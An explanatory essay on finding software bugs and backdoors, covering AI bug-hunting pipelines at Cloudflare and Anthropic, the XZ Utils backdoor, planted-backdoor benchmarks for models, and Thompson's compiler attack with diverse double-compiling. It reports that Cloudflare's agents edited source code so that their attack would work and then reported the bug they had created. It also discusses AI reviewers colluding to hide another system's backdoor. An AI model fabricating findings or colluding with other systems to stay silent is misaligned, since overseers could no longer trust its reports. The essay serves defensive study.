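Even a perfectly accurate test can leave open whether a program's behavior is intended. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that proved a function for executing commands did so, then reported this as a critical vulnerability. Someone has to decide whom the program should protect against and what those people should be unable to do. A model can infer part of the answer from the code and its documentation, as in Anthropic's test on logic bugs, but only the maintainers can confirm it.

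Recognizing a known bug also takes judgement. Garrity found 18 bugs in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and a search of the project's history could have caught those. Telling whether two differently worded reports share a cause is harder. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Glasswing partner, had 13,841 findings in its system, or about 96 million possible pairs. Its software first picks a few likely matches by comparing features such as file names, functions and unusual words. A language model then decides whether a single fix would close several findings.

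Baxevanis judges severity by comparing the resources an attack requires with the harm it does to the network. A bug that any computer on the network can trigger is worse than one that requires special access. Models tend to overrate severity. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers usually rate a bug when they publish an advisory, so this sample probably leaves out many reports that they rejected.

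### The same reports in front of different people

People disagreed about what counts as a bug long before language models wrote reports. For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Kim Herzig, Sascha Just and Andreas Zeller read more than 7,000 reports from five Java projects and concluded that about a third of those labelled as bugs were something else, such as requests for new features or better documentation. Most of these reports came from people who used or developed the software, so familiarity with a project doesn't eliminate mislabelling.

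The maintainers of curl have judged reports much more harshly than Anthropic's security firms. In May, Daniel Stenberg's team examined five Mythos findings that the report described as confirmed. According to Garrity, three were false positives, one was a bug but not a vulnerability, and one was a vulnerability that Stenberg rated as low severity. Anthropic later sent curl a larger batch. By November, according to VulnCheck, the team had decided that 19 of the 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. It had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports it had decided. These numbers come second-hand from a post by Stenberg, which KIberblick couldn't see when it tried to check them.

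The curl results and the 94.2% can both be accurate. The firms mainly judge whether a bug exists, while Stenberg also decides whether it breaks a promise that curl makes to its users. VulnCheck links the later batch to the OSS Scanner, whose reports reach maintainers without outside review. Curl has also been examined unusually closely, and Baxevanis found that almost no candidates survive triage in such code. By contrast, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

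### A second agent told to disprove the first

Because human review is slow, Cloudflare tries to remove false reports before a person sees them. An agent called a Hunter looks for bugs. Before reporting one, it must state who the attacker is and what protection the attack gets past, and supply a test that runs on the original code. Cloudflare added the test requirement because agents sometimes edited the source so that their attack would work, then reported the bug they had created.

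Ordinary software first checks that the files named in the report exist and that the test is valid code. A separate agent, the Validator, then tries to prove the report wrong, but can't file findings of its own. Reports that survive go to a second system, built on a different model, which merges duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach the code in Cloudflare's live services.

By June, the Hunters had produced 20,799 candidates, and about 12,057 had survived validation. Another search system brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or belonged elsewhere, leaving 7,245 for its engineers. The Validator did not judge all of the roughly 8,700 candidates that failed to survive validation to be false, because they included duplicates and reports that still needed a person to reproduce them.

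Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs. Suppose a Hunter reports that tier 3 makes the shop program read past its array. The Validator finds that the website offers only tiers 0 to 2 and concludes that nobody can exploit the bug. It has overlooked a program that imports orders from a spreadsheet without checking the tier. Telling the Validator to disprove reports encourages this kind of argument, which is correct about the website but ignores other routes to the bug. A different model might notice the import program, but the HoF-Bench results suggest that models often overlook the same things.

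As in the AI Cyber Challenge, the rule that every finding needs a working test can exclude real bugs. One of Cloudflare's agents couldn't finish its test without a computer running FreeBSD, a less common operating system. Cloudflare lets agents request missing equipment and reruns the task once someone provides it. This doesn't help much with bugs that appear only when several valid steps happen in the wrong order. Baxevanis says agents working alone are bad at finding these, and recommends having them suggest sequences for a conventional testing tool to run.

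Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many bugs its system misses. The share of reports rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, which the company attributes to giving the Hunters better background information. The share would also fall if the Validator accepted more false reports. People could estimate how often real bugs are rejected by rechecking a random sample of the rejected reports. If they rechecked 300 and found no real bug, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected reports were real.

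### Accepting every report or taking a vote

A team with several detectors also has to decide how many must agree before a person looks at a report. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a bug. Three independent detectors each find 60% of the bugs and wrongly flag 5% of the bug-free functions.

If the team accepts any report, 6.4% of the bugs escape, as in the first example with three detectors. A sound function causes no work only when all three leave it alone. The expected numbers are

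bugs found = 10 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 9.4

false alarms = 9,990 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 1,425.

If at least two detectors must agree, the numbers are

bugs found = 10 × (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³) ≈ 6.5

false alarms = 9,990 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) ≈ 72.

| Rule | Bugs found | False alarms | Functions to check per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 6.0 | 500 | 84 |
| Any of the three | 9.4 | 1,425 | 153 |
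| At least two of three | 6.5 | 72 | 12 |
| All three | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If each check takes an hour, the any-report rule requires about 36 working weeks of checking and the two-vote rule requires two. The any-report rule finds 2.9 more bugs but adds about 470 false alarms for each one. The extra work might be worthwhile for bugs in code that checks a bank's certificates, but is unlikely to be for bugs in a photo viewer.

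The averages hide which bugs the vote discards. Suppose one bug depends on an obscure rule that only the first detector handles well. That detector finds it 60% of the time, and each of the others finds it 2% of the time. The any-report rule catches the bug with probability

1 − 0.4 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62.

Under the two-vote rule, the first detector needs support from one of the others, or they must both find the bug without it:

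0.6 × (1 − 0.98²) + 0.4 × 0.02² ≈ 0.024.

Voting cuts the chance of catching this bug from 62% to about 2%. A bug that each detector finds 90% of the time would still be caught 97% of the time.

Voting also removes fewer false alarms if the detectors make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all three flag the same 500 sound functions, and every voting rule leaves 500 false alarms.

A validator can do better than a vote because its task is easier. A second detector has to find the bug among 10,000 functions, while a validator only has to check one claim about one function. If a validator keeps 90% of the real bugs and rejects 95% of the false alarms, running it on every report leaves 8.4 bugs and 71 false alarms. That is nearly two more bugs than the vote finds, for the same amount of human work. The validator could reject up to 30% of the real bugs and still find as many as the vote.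 But these figures don't separate subtle bugs from obvious ones, and a validator is probably most likely to reject the subtle ones.

If a report includes a reproducible test, such as an input that makes the real program corrupt its memory, no other detector needs to agree. Suppose 5 of the 10 bugs can be demonstrated this way, and any detector that reports one can supply a working test. The team can accept those reports immediately and find about 4.7 of the 5. Using the two-vote rule for the other reports adds about 3.2 bugs, for a total of 7.9 with at most 72 false alarms, compared with 6.5 bugs from voting on every report.

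This doesn't help with the other five bugs. They might include the half-price sale, where a test can show the price but not what the owner meant to charge. Rejecting every report without a crash would exclude all five, while accepting every report would bring back the false alarms. Developers can move some bugs from the second group to the first by writing more of their rules as assertions.

### More reports than anyone can fix

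Correct reports still take time to act on. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs and that maintainers had patched 75 of them. A patch for a serious bug took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious bugs that it hadn't yet reported.

Companies fixed their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't need to coordinate with volunteers elsewhere. KIberblick's own search for open-source bugs has had 80% of its 120 findings fixed, compared with 12% for Glasswing. It checks every finding before reporting it, but it covers only 15 projects, which makes each report easier to follow up.

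Between early September and early November, the number of reports to maintainers in Anthropic's ledger rose by about 2,800, while the dashboard's count of patched bugs rose by 208. Patches always lag behind reports, so the gap may narrow, but maintainers would have to patch bugs many times faster to close it. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* repeats Anthropic's warning that its patch count doesn't measure how many people have done so.

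Anthropic is short of reviewers, so it has let maintainers do more of the reviewing. When it opened the OSS Scanner to applications in October, it had found more than 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of such reports to 3,225, mainly because many duplicated its other findings, which means maintainers had received many reports of bugs that Anthropic had already described to them. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, like ordinary bugs, because it receives so many.

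Sending reports straight to maintainers also gives them more control over what happens next. A maintainer who had hidden the bug could reply that the behaviour was intended, or never answer. The 90-day deadline limits how long this can work, because Anthropic eventually publishes the details and other people can judge them. Unreviewed reports from the OSS Scanner have no such deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

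## A defect hidden on purpose: the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, one of its two maintainers, known only as Jia Tan, published releases that contained a backdoor. Jia Tan also received the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, and so could decide what happened to them.

### How the backdoor reached users

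Lasse Collin had maintained XZ for years as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, a harmless one, to October 2021. Many useful patches followed. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to hand over his role. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented both. Collin had little time and Jia Tan was helping, so by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly.

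The backdoor had two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added binary files containing disguised malicious machine code to the project's test folder. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as an archive for Linux distributions to build from. The archive included an altered build script that was not in the repository. This script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into XZ's library, liblzma. The test files were harmless without the script, according to Collin's statement on the project's website (Tukaani, *xz backdoor*, 2024).

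The target was OpenSSH, whose server lets people log in to a computer remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified it to load another library that does. On those systems, the backdoor would let the attacker run commands without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that remote logins to his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. A rejected login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how a running program uses memory. He recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two paths diverged. He warned Debian privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, and published his findings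 the next day. Few distributions had adopted the backdoored versions by then, most of them only in pre-release systems.

### What each method could have noticed

A reviewer of the repository could see the test files but not the script that used them. Binary test files are normal in a compression project, and XZ's documentation had long explained that many were made by hand and so had no source code. But Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used the malicious files, which a simple check could have revealed. A contributor to the Linux news site LWN suggested that a reviewer should have asked how to regenerate the files, but added that overworked maintainers struggle to do this kind of vetting. On 9 March, Jia Tan replaced the files and claimed to have remade them from a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce them, but nobody asked for the seed.

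The repository also contained a suspicious change that anyone could read. XZ's build process compiles a tiny program to check whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that lets software restrict its own access to files. Jia Tan added a typo to that program, so it never compiled and the build always treated Landlock as unavailable. A careful reviewer, or a test on a computer known to support Landlock, could have caught this. The typo looks like an ordinary mistake, and Cox could not determine why the attacker added it.

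Fuzzing had almost no chance of finding the backdoor. In July 2023, Jia Tan got OSS-Fuzz to build XZ without the feature that the backdoor would later use to start running. Leaving the feature on would probably not have helped. The altered script inserted the malicious code only while building a package for certain Linux distributions, the code took effect only inside the OpenSSH server, and it accepted only commands that passed a cryptographic check, which only the attacker could produce.

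On 4 March, Valgrind began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions at the point where the backdoor started. Jia Tan responded with a change presented as a fix, then altered the backdoor to make the errors stop. The explanation for the errors therefore came from the attacker. If someone else had insisted on finding the cause, the attack might have failed three weeks earlier.

A static analyser that reads C source code would have found nothing, because the malicious code was already compiled. An analyser that reads build scripts might have flagged the altered script, but only if someone had run it on the release archive. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a related tool, Foreman, that monitors which files each stage of a build opens. Foreman's developers specified that the compilation stage should not read XZ's test files. When they built the compromised version, Foreman warned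 about the two files that held the malicious code. The rule is sensible for almost any project, but they wrote it after the attack had revealed where the code was hidden.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the altered script. But release archives for C programs often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file is not suspicious in itself. A useful comparison would regenerate those files and look for differences. According to the LWN contributor, no tool existed to check that a release matched its repository. The archive had a valid digital signature, but it was Jia Tan's, so it confirmed only who had made the release.

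Someone could also have compared the compiled library with an older version. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison, made after the attack. The system found 79 functions that differed between versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. A language model summarized each function and scored how sensitive its behaviour was, and then a model used the five highest-scoring functions to judge whether the update was malicious. Both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini put malicious functions among the top five. GPT-5 judged the update malicious, but GPT-5 mini judged it harmless when it relied on its own summaries. These models may have learned about the attack in training, so the results do not show that they would have caught it in February 2024.

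Freund could tell that something had changed because the new version was half a second slower than the old one. He didn't need a theory of how an attacker might hide code. The delay came from the backdoor searching tables of function names in memory, a side effect the attacker might have avoided. The delay also didn't appear at first when Freund started the server by hand, so an automated speed test in an artificial setting might have missed it.

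### Deliberate bugs sent to Linux

Researchers had already tested whether reviewers would notice deliberate bugs. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers under invented identities. Each patch appeared to fix a small problem, but the researchers meant it to complete a vulnerability whose other parts were already in the code. They said they warned the maintainers before any faulty patch could enter the kernel. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), presented the experiment as evidence that such patches could pass review.

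The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later disagreed, concluding that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. Either way, the experiment involved only a handful of patches, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

The maintainers had not agreed to take part, and many objected that the researchers had wasted volunteers' time and abused their trust. The university's ethics board had decided that the study did not count as research on human subjects. In April 2021, another member of the research group, a student, sent a batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected a second experiment, but the student said a new static analyser had produced them. Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

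Kernel developers then reviewed 435 earlier changes from the university and found that 39, roughly one in eleven, still needed correcting. Most of the contributors seem to have been trying to help. When honest mistakes are this common, an attacker's bug can easily pass for one. Malice is also hard to rule out, as the dispute over the April patches shows, because the code alone could not establish what the student had intended.

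### Models tested on planted backdoors

Planting bugs in copies of software avoids the ethical problem, because nobody deceives a real maintainer. OpenAI did this for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. According to IEEE Spectrum, CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, and paid human reviewers caught about 25%. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. It reviewed short chatbot answers, which are much easier to search than a large project.

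More recent tests use whole programs. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents compiled network software without its source code. An agent usually had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and identify the function responsible. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of tasks, although the researchers made little effort to disguise the backdoors. Across all models, 28% of tests on clean programs produced a false report.

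In one of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function but did not recognise it as malicious. The researchers had changed dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to computers on a network, so that it would run any command contained in a certain kind of message. Claude noted that the function ran commands, but because dnsmasq legitimately runs scripts, it moved on without checking where the command came from. An attacker could exploit this by placing malicious behaviour where users expect something similar.

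Some models make fewer false reports. On the benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, one version of GPT-5.2-Codex has a detection rate of 46% with no false reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a detection rate of 49% but wrongly flagged 17% of clean programs. The results include no model newer than GPT-5.4, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

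Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built a detector called LILY that uses no language model. It fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes and records the system calls that each input causes. A system call is a request to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. LILY reports an input only if both of these are true:

- The new version responds with a combination of system calls that it does not produce on a set of ordinary inputs.
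- The old version does not respond to the same input with that combination.

In 2011, for instance, an attacker replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with one that gave control of the computer to anyone who entered a username containing a smiley face. When the fuzzer tries such a username, the server opens a network connection and starts a command shell. LILY flags this and narrows 1,407 changed lines to seven.

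For their tests, Kokkonis and colleagues inserted 13 backdoors, three of them from real attacks, into individual changes and whole releases. They also measured false alarms on 482 harmless changes and releases. The table compares their results with those of the model-based tests.

| Detector | Material | Planted backdoors detected | False alarms on clean material |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILY | Individual source-code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
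| LILY | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, in Udeshi and colleagues' system | Updates to compiled programs | 64% | about 4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |

These rates don't show which detector is best, because the tests used different backdoors and material. LILY also had an older, clean version to compare against, which the agents in Quesma's test did not have.

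The 4% false-alarm rate for GPT-5 mini is calculated from other figures. Udeshi and colleagues report a precision of 0.98, which means that 98% of the updates the system called malicious were malicious. They made 294 infected updates and 98 clean ones. The system found 64% of the infected updates, or about 188, so a precision of 0.98 implies about four false alarms, or 4% of the clean updates. If only one update in 10,000 were malicious, the same system would raise about 400 false alarms for each malicious update, and it would still miss 36% of the malicious ones.

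LILY's false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about 20 false alarms among 10,000 changes, which is far more manageable. The rate is low because LILY raises an alarm only when two conditions are both met. On individual changes, the first condition alone caused false alarms in 14% of runs and the second alone in 10%. Kokkonis and colleagues tested each condition alone only on harmless code, so they did not measure how many backdoors LILY misses by requiring both. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 clean programs with no false alarms, and their benchmark has only 33 tasks.

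LILY's tests did not include the XZ backdoor. Like other fuzzers, it would probably have missed the backdoor, because an input has to trigger the malicious behaviour before LILY can compare anything.

### One change against every detector

An attacker's change has to get past every detector, so each additional detection method can restrict how the attacker writes it. In XZ, keeping the script out of the repository avoided ordinary code review but made the release archive differ from the repository. Disguising the code as test data hid it from source-code analysers but forced the build to read test files. If other methods had also been checking for both signs, the attacker would have needed a different design, perhaps a much more difficult one.

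An attacker who gets caught also loses years of work. Jia Tan contributed to XZ for more than two years before publishing the backdoor. If each attempt takes two years and has a 10% chance of escaping detection, an attacker needs ten attempts on average, or 20 years of work, for one success. A group could run several identities at once, but each failure would make maintainers more suspicious of the others. Imperfect detectors can therefore deter attackers even though they can't guarantee finding a particular backdoor.

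That 10% is realistic only if the attacker can't test the change first. Attackers can often test privately, as in the first example with three detectors, because LILY's code and many fuzzers and static analysers are public, and anyone can pay to use a commercial language model. The contractors who wrote bugs for CriticGPT did a mild version of this when they checked that an existing model missed their bugs at least some of the time.

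The attacker can also look for a type of bug that every detector handles badly, like type Z in the earlier calculation. LILY is weak on code that its fuzzer can't reach. Kokkonis and colleagues found that, across 337 code changes, the fuzzer ran only about 32% of the changed lines on average, mainly because developers had written poor harnesses. Additional detectors that depended on the same harnesses would also miss the remaining lines.

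Some attacks are spread over several code changes. Kokkonis and colleagues reproduced a 2021 attack on the PHP programming language, in which the attacker added a backdoor, removed it as if correcting an error, and then restored it. LILY caught both insertions in 80% of runs, because the final step of each was visible by itself. XZ was harder because the June 2023 patches that added the start-up feature looked like an ordinary speed improvement. Someone reviewing each change separately had little reason to connect those patches with test files added eight months later. *PRWeaver* (2026) introduces a benchmark of attacks spread over several pull requests (proposed sets of changes), because earlier benchmarks had not systematically tested whether model-based reviewers could connect the evidence.

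A reviewer can block a malicious change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) warns that tests usually count this as a success, even though the contributor could fix the harmless problem the reviewer named and resubmit the change with the real defect intact. The paper's system, PRGuard, states a specific suspected vulnerability, then checks the facts behind that suspicion against the rest of the repository. The researchers used it to confirm twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five projects, though these were not necessarily deliberate.

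Using diverse search methods doesn't help if none of them examines the file that contains the defect. XZ's altered script was in the release archive but not in the repository, so even ten different models searching the repository would have missed it. Adding the release archive to the search would have helped more than adding another model. Maintainers can check for such gaps by listing every file that affects the program users receive and confirming that at least one detector examines each file.

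### Detectors that the attacker can't try

Grabowski and colleagues recommend that defenders use private models because they expect attackers to adjust malware until public models miss it. But a private model may share the public models' blind spots, and then malware that evades the public models will probably evade the private one too.

The AI Cyber Challenge results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose an attacker could test bugs against the seven competing systems, while the defender secretly used conventional fuzzing. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (54%), but only two of the nine that all seven systems missed (22%). If the attacker could instead test only against fuzzing, the defender could secretly use the seven systems. Together, those systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%), and 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed (76%).

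| Detector the attacker can test | Secret detector | Secret detector finds, of all 63 | Secret detector finds, of those that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven AIxCC systems | Conventional fuzzing | 54% | 22% |
| Conventional fuzzing | Seven AIxCC systems | 86% | 76% |

Testing beforehand would more than halve the chance of detection in the first case but only slightly reduce it in the second. The seven systems already included fuzzers, so a secret fuzzer added little, while the systems' other methods could find much of what a fuzzer missed. The numbers are small, and a real attacker would design a bug instead of picking one from a list, so the secret detector could do worse in both cases.

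A backdoor stays in the code while detectors improve, and an attacker can't test it against a model that doesn't exist yet. Newer models did much better in Anthropic's logic-bug test, so rescanning old code with each new model could expose backdoors that would have escaped detection when they were written. Rescanning doesn't help if the attacker has already used the backdoor and left.

Random checks can also make a strict but inconvenient detector practical. An attacker can weaken LILY by planting, in its collection of ordinary behaviour, inputs that will later trigger a backdoor. When Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this with 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for individual changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3% for changes and 18% for releases. They suggest using the strict mode on a random sample, so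 that an attacker can't predict which changes it will check. If it checked one change in five, four out of five attacks would still face only the weaker mode.

If a detector is kept secret, outsiders can't measure its recall, and its owner may overestimate it. The attacker may also be one of the people trusted with the secret, as a maintainer like Jia Tan probably would have been. Kokkonis and colleagues propose that the website hosting a project run LILY independently and notify everyone involved, so that no single maintainer could switch it off or hide its reports.

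### When AI systems write and review the code

Language models increasingly write code that other models review, so a shared mistake can get through without anyone intending it. Suppose a model misinterprets the owner's rule about half-price sales when writing the shop's pricing function. A reviewing model with similar training may misinterpret the rule in the same way and approve the code. This resembles the Knight–Leveson result, except that the mistake is shared by an author and a reviewer instead of two authors.

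Using a reviewer from another company should help somewhat, but the HoF-Bench results suggest that much of the overlap will remain. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They tested general questions, not code review, but a code reviewer with the same preference would be most lenient towards the author whose mistakes it was least able to detect.

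Collusion is a different problem, in which a detector recognizes a defect but deliberately doesn't report it, perhaps because it shares a goal with the system that wrote the code. This is hard to distinguish from a blind spot from the outside, because both result in a missing report. Planting bugs that detectors can't tell from real ones can help, because a detector trying to protect another system's backdoor would risk ignoring a planted bug and lowering its measured recall.

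The researcher K. Eric Drexler argues that developers can make collusion between AI systems difficult. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and the essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he recommends using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks. Some would propose solutions and others would look for faults in them. Developers would limit the systems' memory and communication, and reward them for exposing problems. To collude, the systems would have to recognize a common interest, settle on the same deception and trust each other to keep it up, all without being noticed, and any one of them could ruin the plan by reporting it.

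Bug-finding suits this argument well because other people can check many reports. Suppose ten detectors all notice a concealed memory error, and each has a 90% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If ten detectors each have an independent 50% chance of failing to report an error, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%. A single detector that reports the error can supply an input that triggers it, so people can confirm the error even if the other nine reported nothing.

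But this calculation also assumes that the detectors are independent. If the ten detectors are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, in which case the chance that none reports the defect stays at 90% however many copies the developer adds. Most of the copies in Anthropic's game-building test chose the same branch name out of harmless habit, but copies this similar might also be able to predict, without communicating, whether the others would report a defect.

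Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more general objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems could probably coordinate as if they were a single agent, even when people try to set them against each other. They might, for example, examine each other's programs and make commitments that people could not verify. If he is right, Drexler's arrangement becomes less reliable as the systems become more capable. Drexler answers that cooperation among the systems is not automatic, and that developers choose many of the conditions that make it easy or hard. Neither position rests on experiments with systems that capable. For today's detectors, the measured overlap in ordinary mistakes is a better-supported reason to doubt that ten models provide ten separate checks.

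Rewarding detectors for exposing defects also requires a reliable way to check whether a reported defect is real. If a developer rewards every accusation, detectors have a reason to invent them, and reviewers may start ignoring their reports. Requiring a working demonstration prevents this for memory errors, but not for bugs like the shop's secret coupon, which produce no crash to show. If nine colluding detectors said the discount was intentional, a majority vote would side with them over a tenth that correctly reported it.

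An accurate bug report also has to reach someone who will act on it. Valgrind's warnings about XZ went to the attacker, who explained them away. A company would run the same risk if it let one model write its code, sort the bug reports and decide which ones people see, however many independent detectors it used.

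## Exposing a tampered compiler with a second compiler

XZ's altered build script was a text file that anyone with the release archive could have read. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a malicious change that appears in no source file. It sits in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code that a computer can run, called an executable.

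Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless consequence of this. A programmer wants a C compiler to accept `\v` as the code for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once the new compiler works, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`. The source now defines `\v` as `\v`, and the number 11 exists only in the executable, which passes it on to every later version.

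Thompson hid an attack in the same way:

1. He added code to the compiler that checked whether it was compiling Unix's login program. If so, it inserted a second password, known to him, that opened any account.
2. He added more code that checked whether the compiler was compiling itself. If so, it inserted both additions.
3. He compiled this source, installed the resulting executable and deleted both additions from the source.

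From then on, compiling the clean source always produced a tampered compiler. Someone could read every line of the source code for the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong, but recompiling them would reproduce the attack.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. The security researcher David A. Wheeler recounts on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug in the attack made the compiler one byte longer with each recompilation. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood the cause. An attacker who avoided that bug would not have left this clue.

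### Compiling the compiler twice

Henry Spencer outlined a countermeasure in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2005) worked it out in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Suppose a tester has a suspect compiler A, which is an executable, and the source code S that supposedly produced it. In the simplest case, an earlier copy of A compiled S to make A. The tester also needs a different compiler, T, that can compile S. The test has three steps:

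1. Compile S with T. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile S again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But both should behave in the same way. If two compilers translate the shop's `final_price` function, the machine code will differ, yet both versions will charge a gold member with a 10% coupon 650 cents for a 1000-cent item. Stage 1 and A are likewise two translations of one program, S. That program happens to be a compiler, so its output is an executable. Given the same input, both translations should therefore produce the same executable:

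compile(S, stage 1) = compile(S, A) = A.

The first equality holds if S is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The tester can check the second by compiling S with A.

| Step | If A is honest | If A carries Thompson's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compile S with A | A | A, because the attack copies itself |
| Compile S with T | Different machine code that behaves like A | A clean compiler |
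| Compile S with that result | A | A clean compiler that differs from A |

The first row shows why ordinary recompilation can't expose the attack. If an older version of the compiler produced A, the tester uses the older version's source in the first step and S in the second.

### What the proof assumes

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means A does exactly what its source specifies. He used one program to find the proof and another to check it.

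The most important assumption is that T compiles the source correctly. T can have bugs and even contain malicious code, as long as neither affects this compilation. T must also support every language feature the source uses.

The tester also has to trust the computer and the comparison program. A tampered operating system could show the tester a clean copy of A while running a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting down the suspect computer and reading its storage directly, or treating the operating system as part of the compiler and testing both together.

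This proof does not assume that the compiler is deterministic. Wheeler needed that assumption for a second proof, which shows that an honest compiler will match under normal conditions. An honest compiler that isn't deterministic may fail the test, but the first proof still applies to any match. A mismatch should therefore be investigated, but it does not prove tampering.

Wheeler argues that the method works despite Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together. He points out that their programs had a million chances to share a failure, while this test has only one relevant input, the compiler's source. Two programmers are very unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident.

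An attacker could tamper with both compilers in the same way, much as Ramana Kumar's false proof exploited bugs in two Lean checkers. But the tester can choose the second compiler (T) after the attacker has finished, write a new one or keep one secret. T can be slow and primitive, since it has to compile only one program. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to tamper with every compiler the tester might choose, and each altered compiler would have to produce exactly the same result. If the tester repeats the process with several compilers, one untampered compiler is enough to produce a mismatch.

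### Tests on four compilers

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The results didn't match, for two reasons unrelated to tampering. A bug in how tcc handled 8-bit numbers made it generate six-byte instructions where three bytes would have been enough. It also stored 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the two spare bytes, so their contents varied. After he changed the source to avoid both problems, the results were identical.

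He then tested two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one malicious. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source, and both generated the same code for a function that calculates factorials. But the malicious compiler altered a program called `login` when compiling it. The result of the double compilation matched the correct compiler but not the malicious one. The malicious compiler's differences included code that looked for the login program, which a correct compiler does not need.

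The largest test used GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect compiler and an Intel compiler as T. Wheeler had to use the same folder name in both builds because GCC stores the name in the executable. He also found that GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, reused part of an earlier stage without recompiling it. After he corrected this, the results of the two builds were identical bit for bit.

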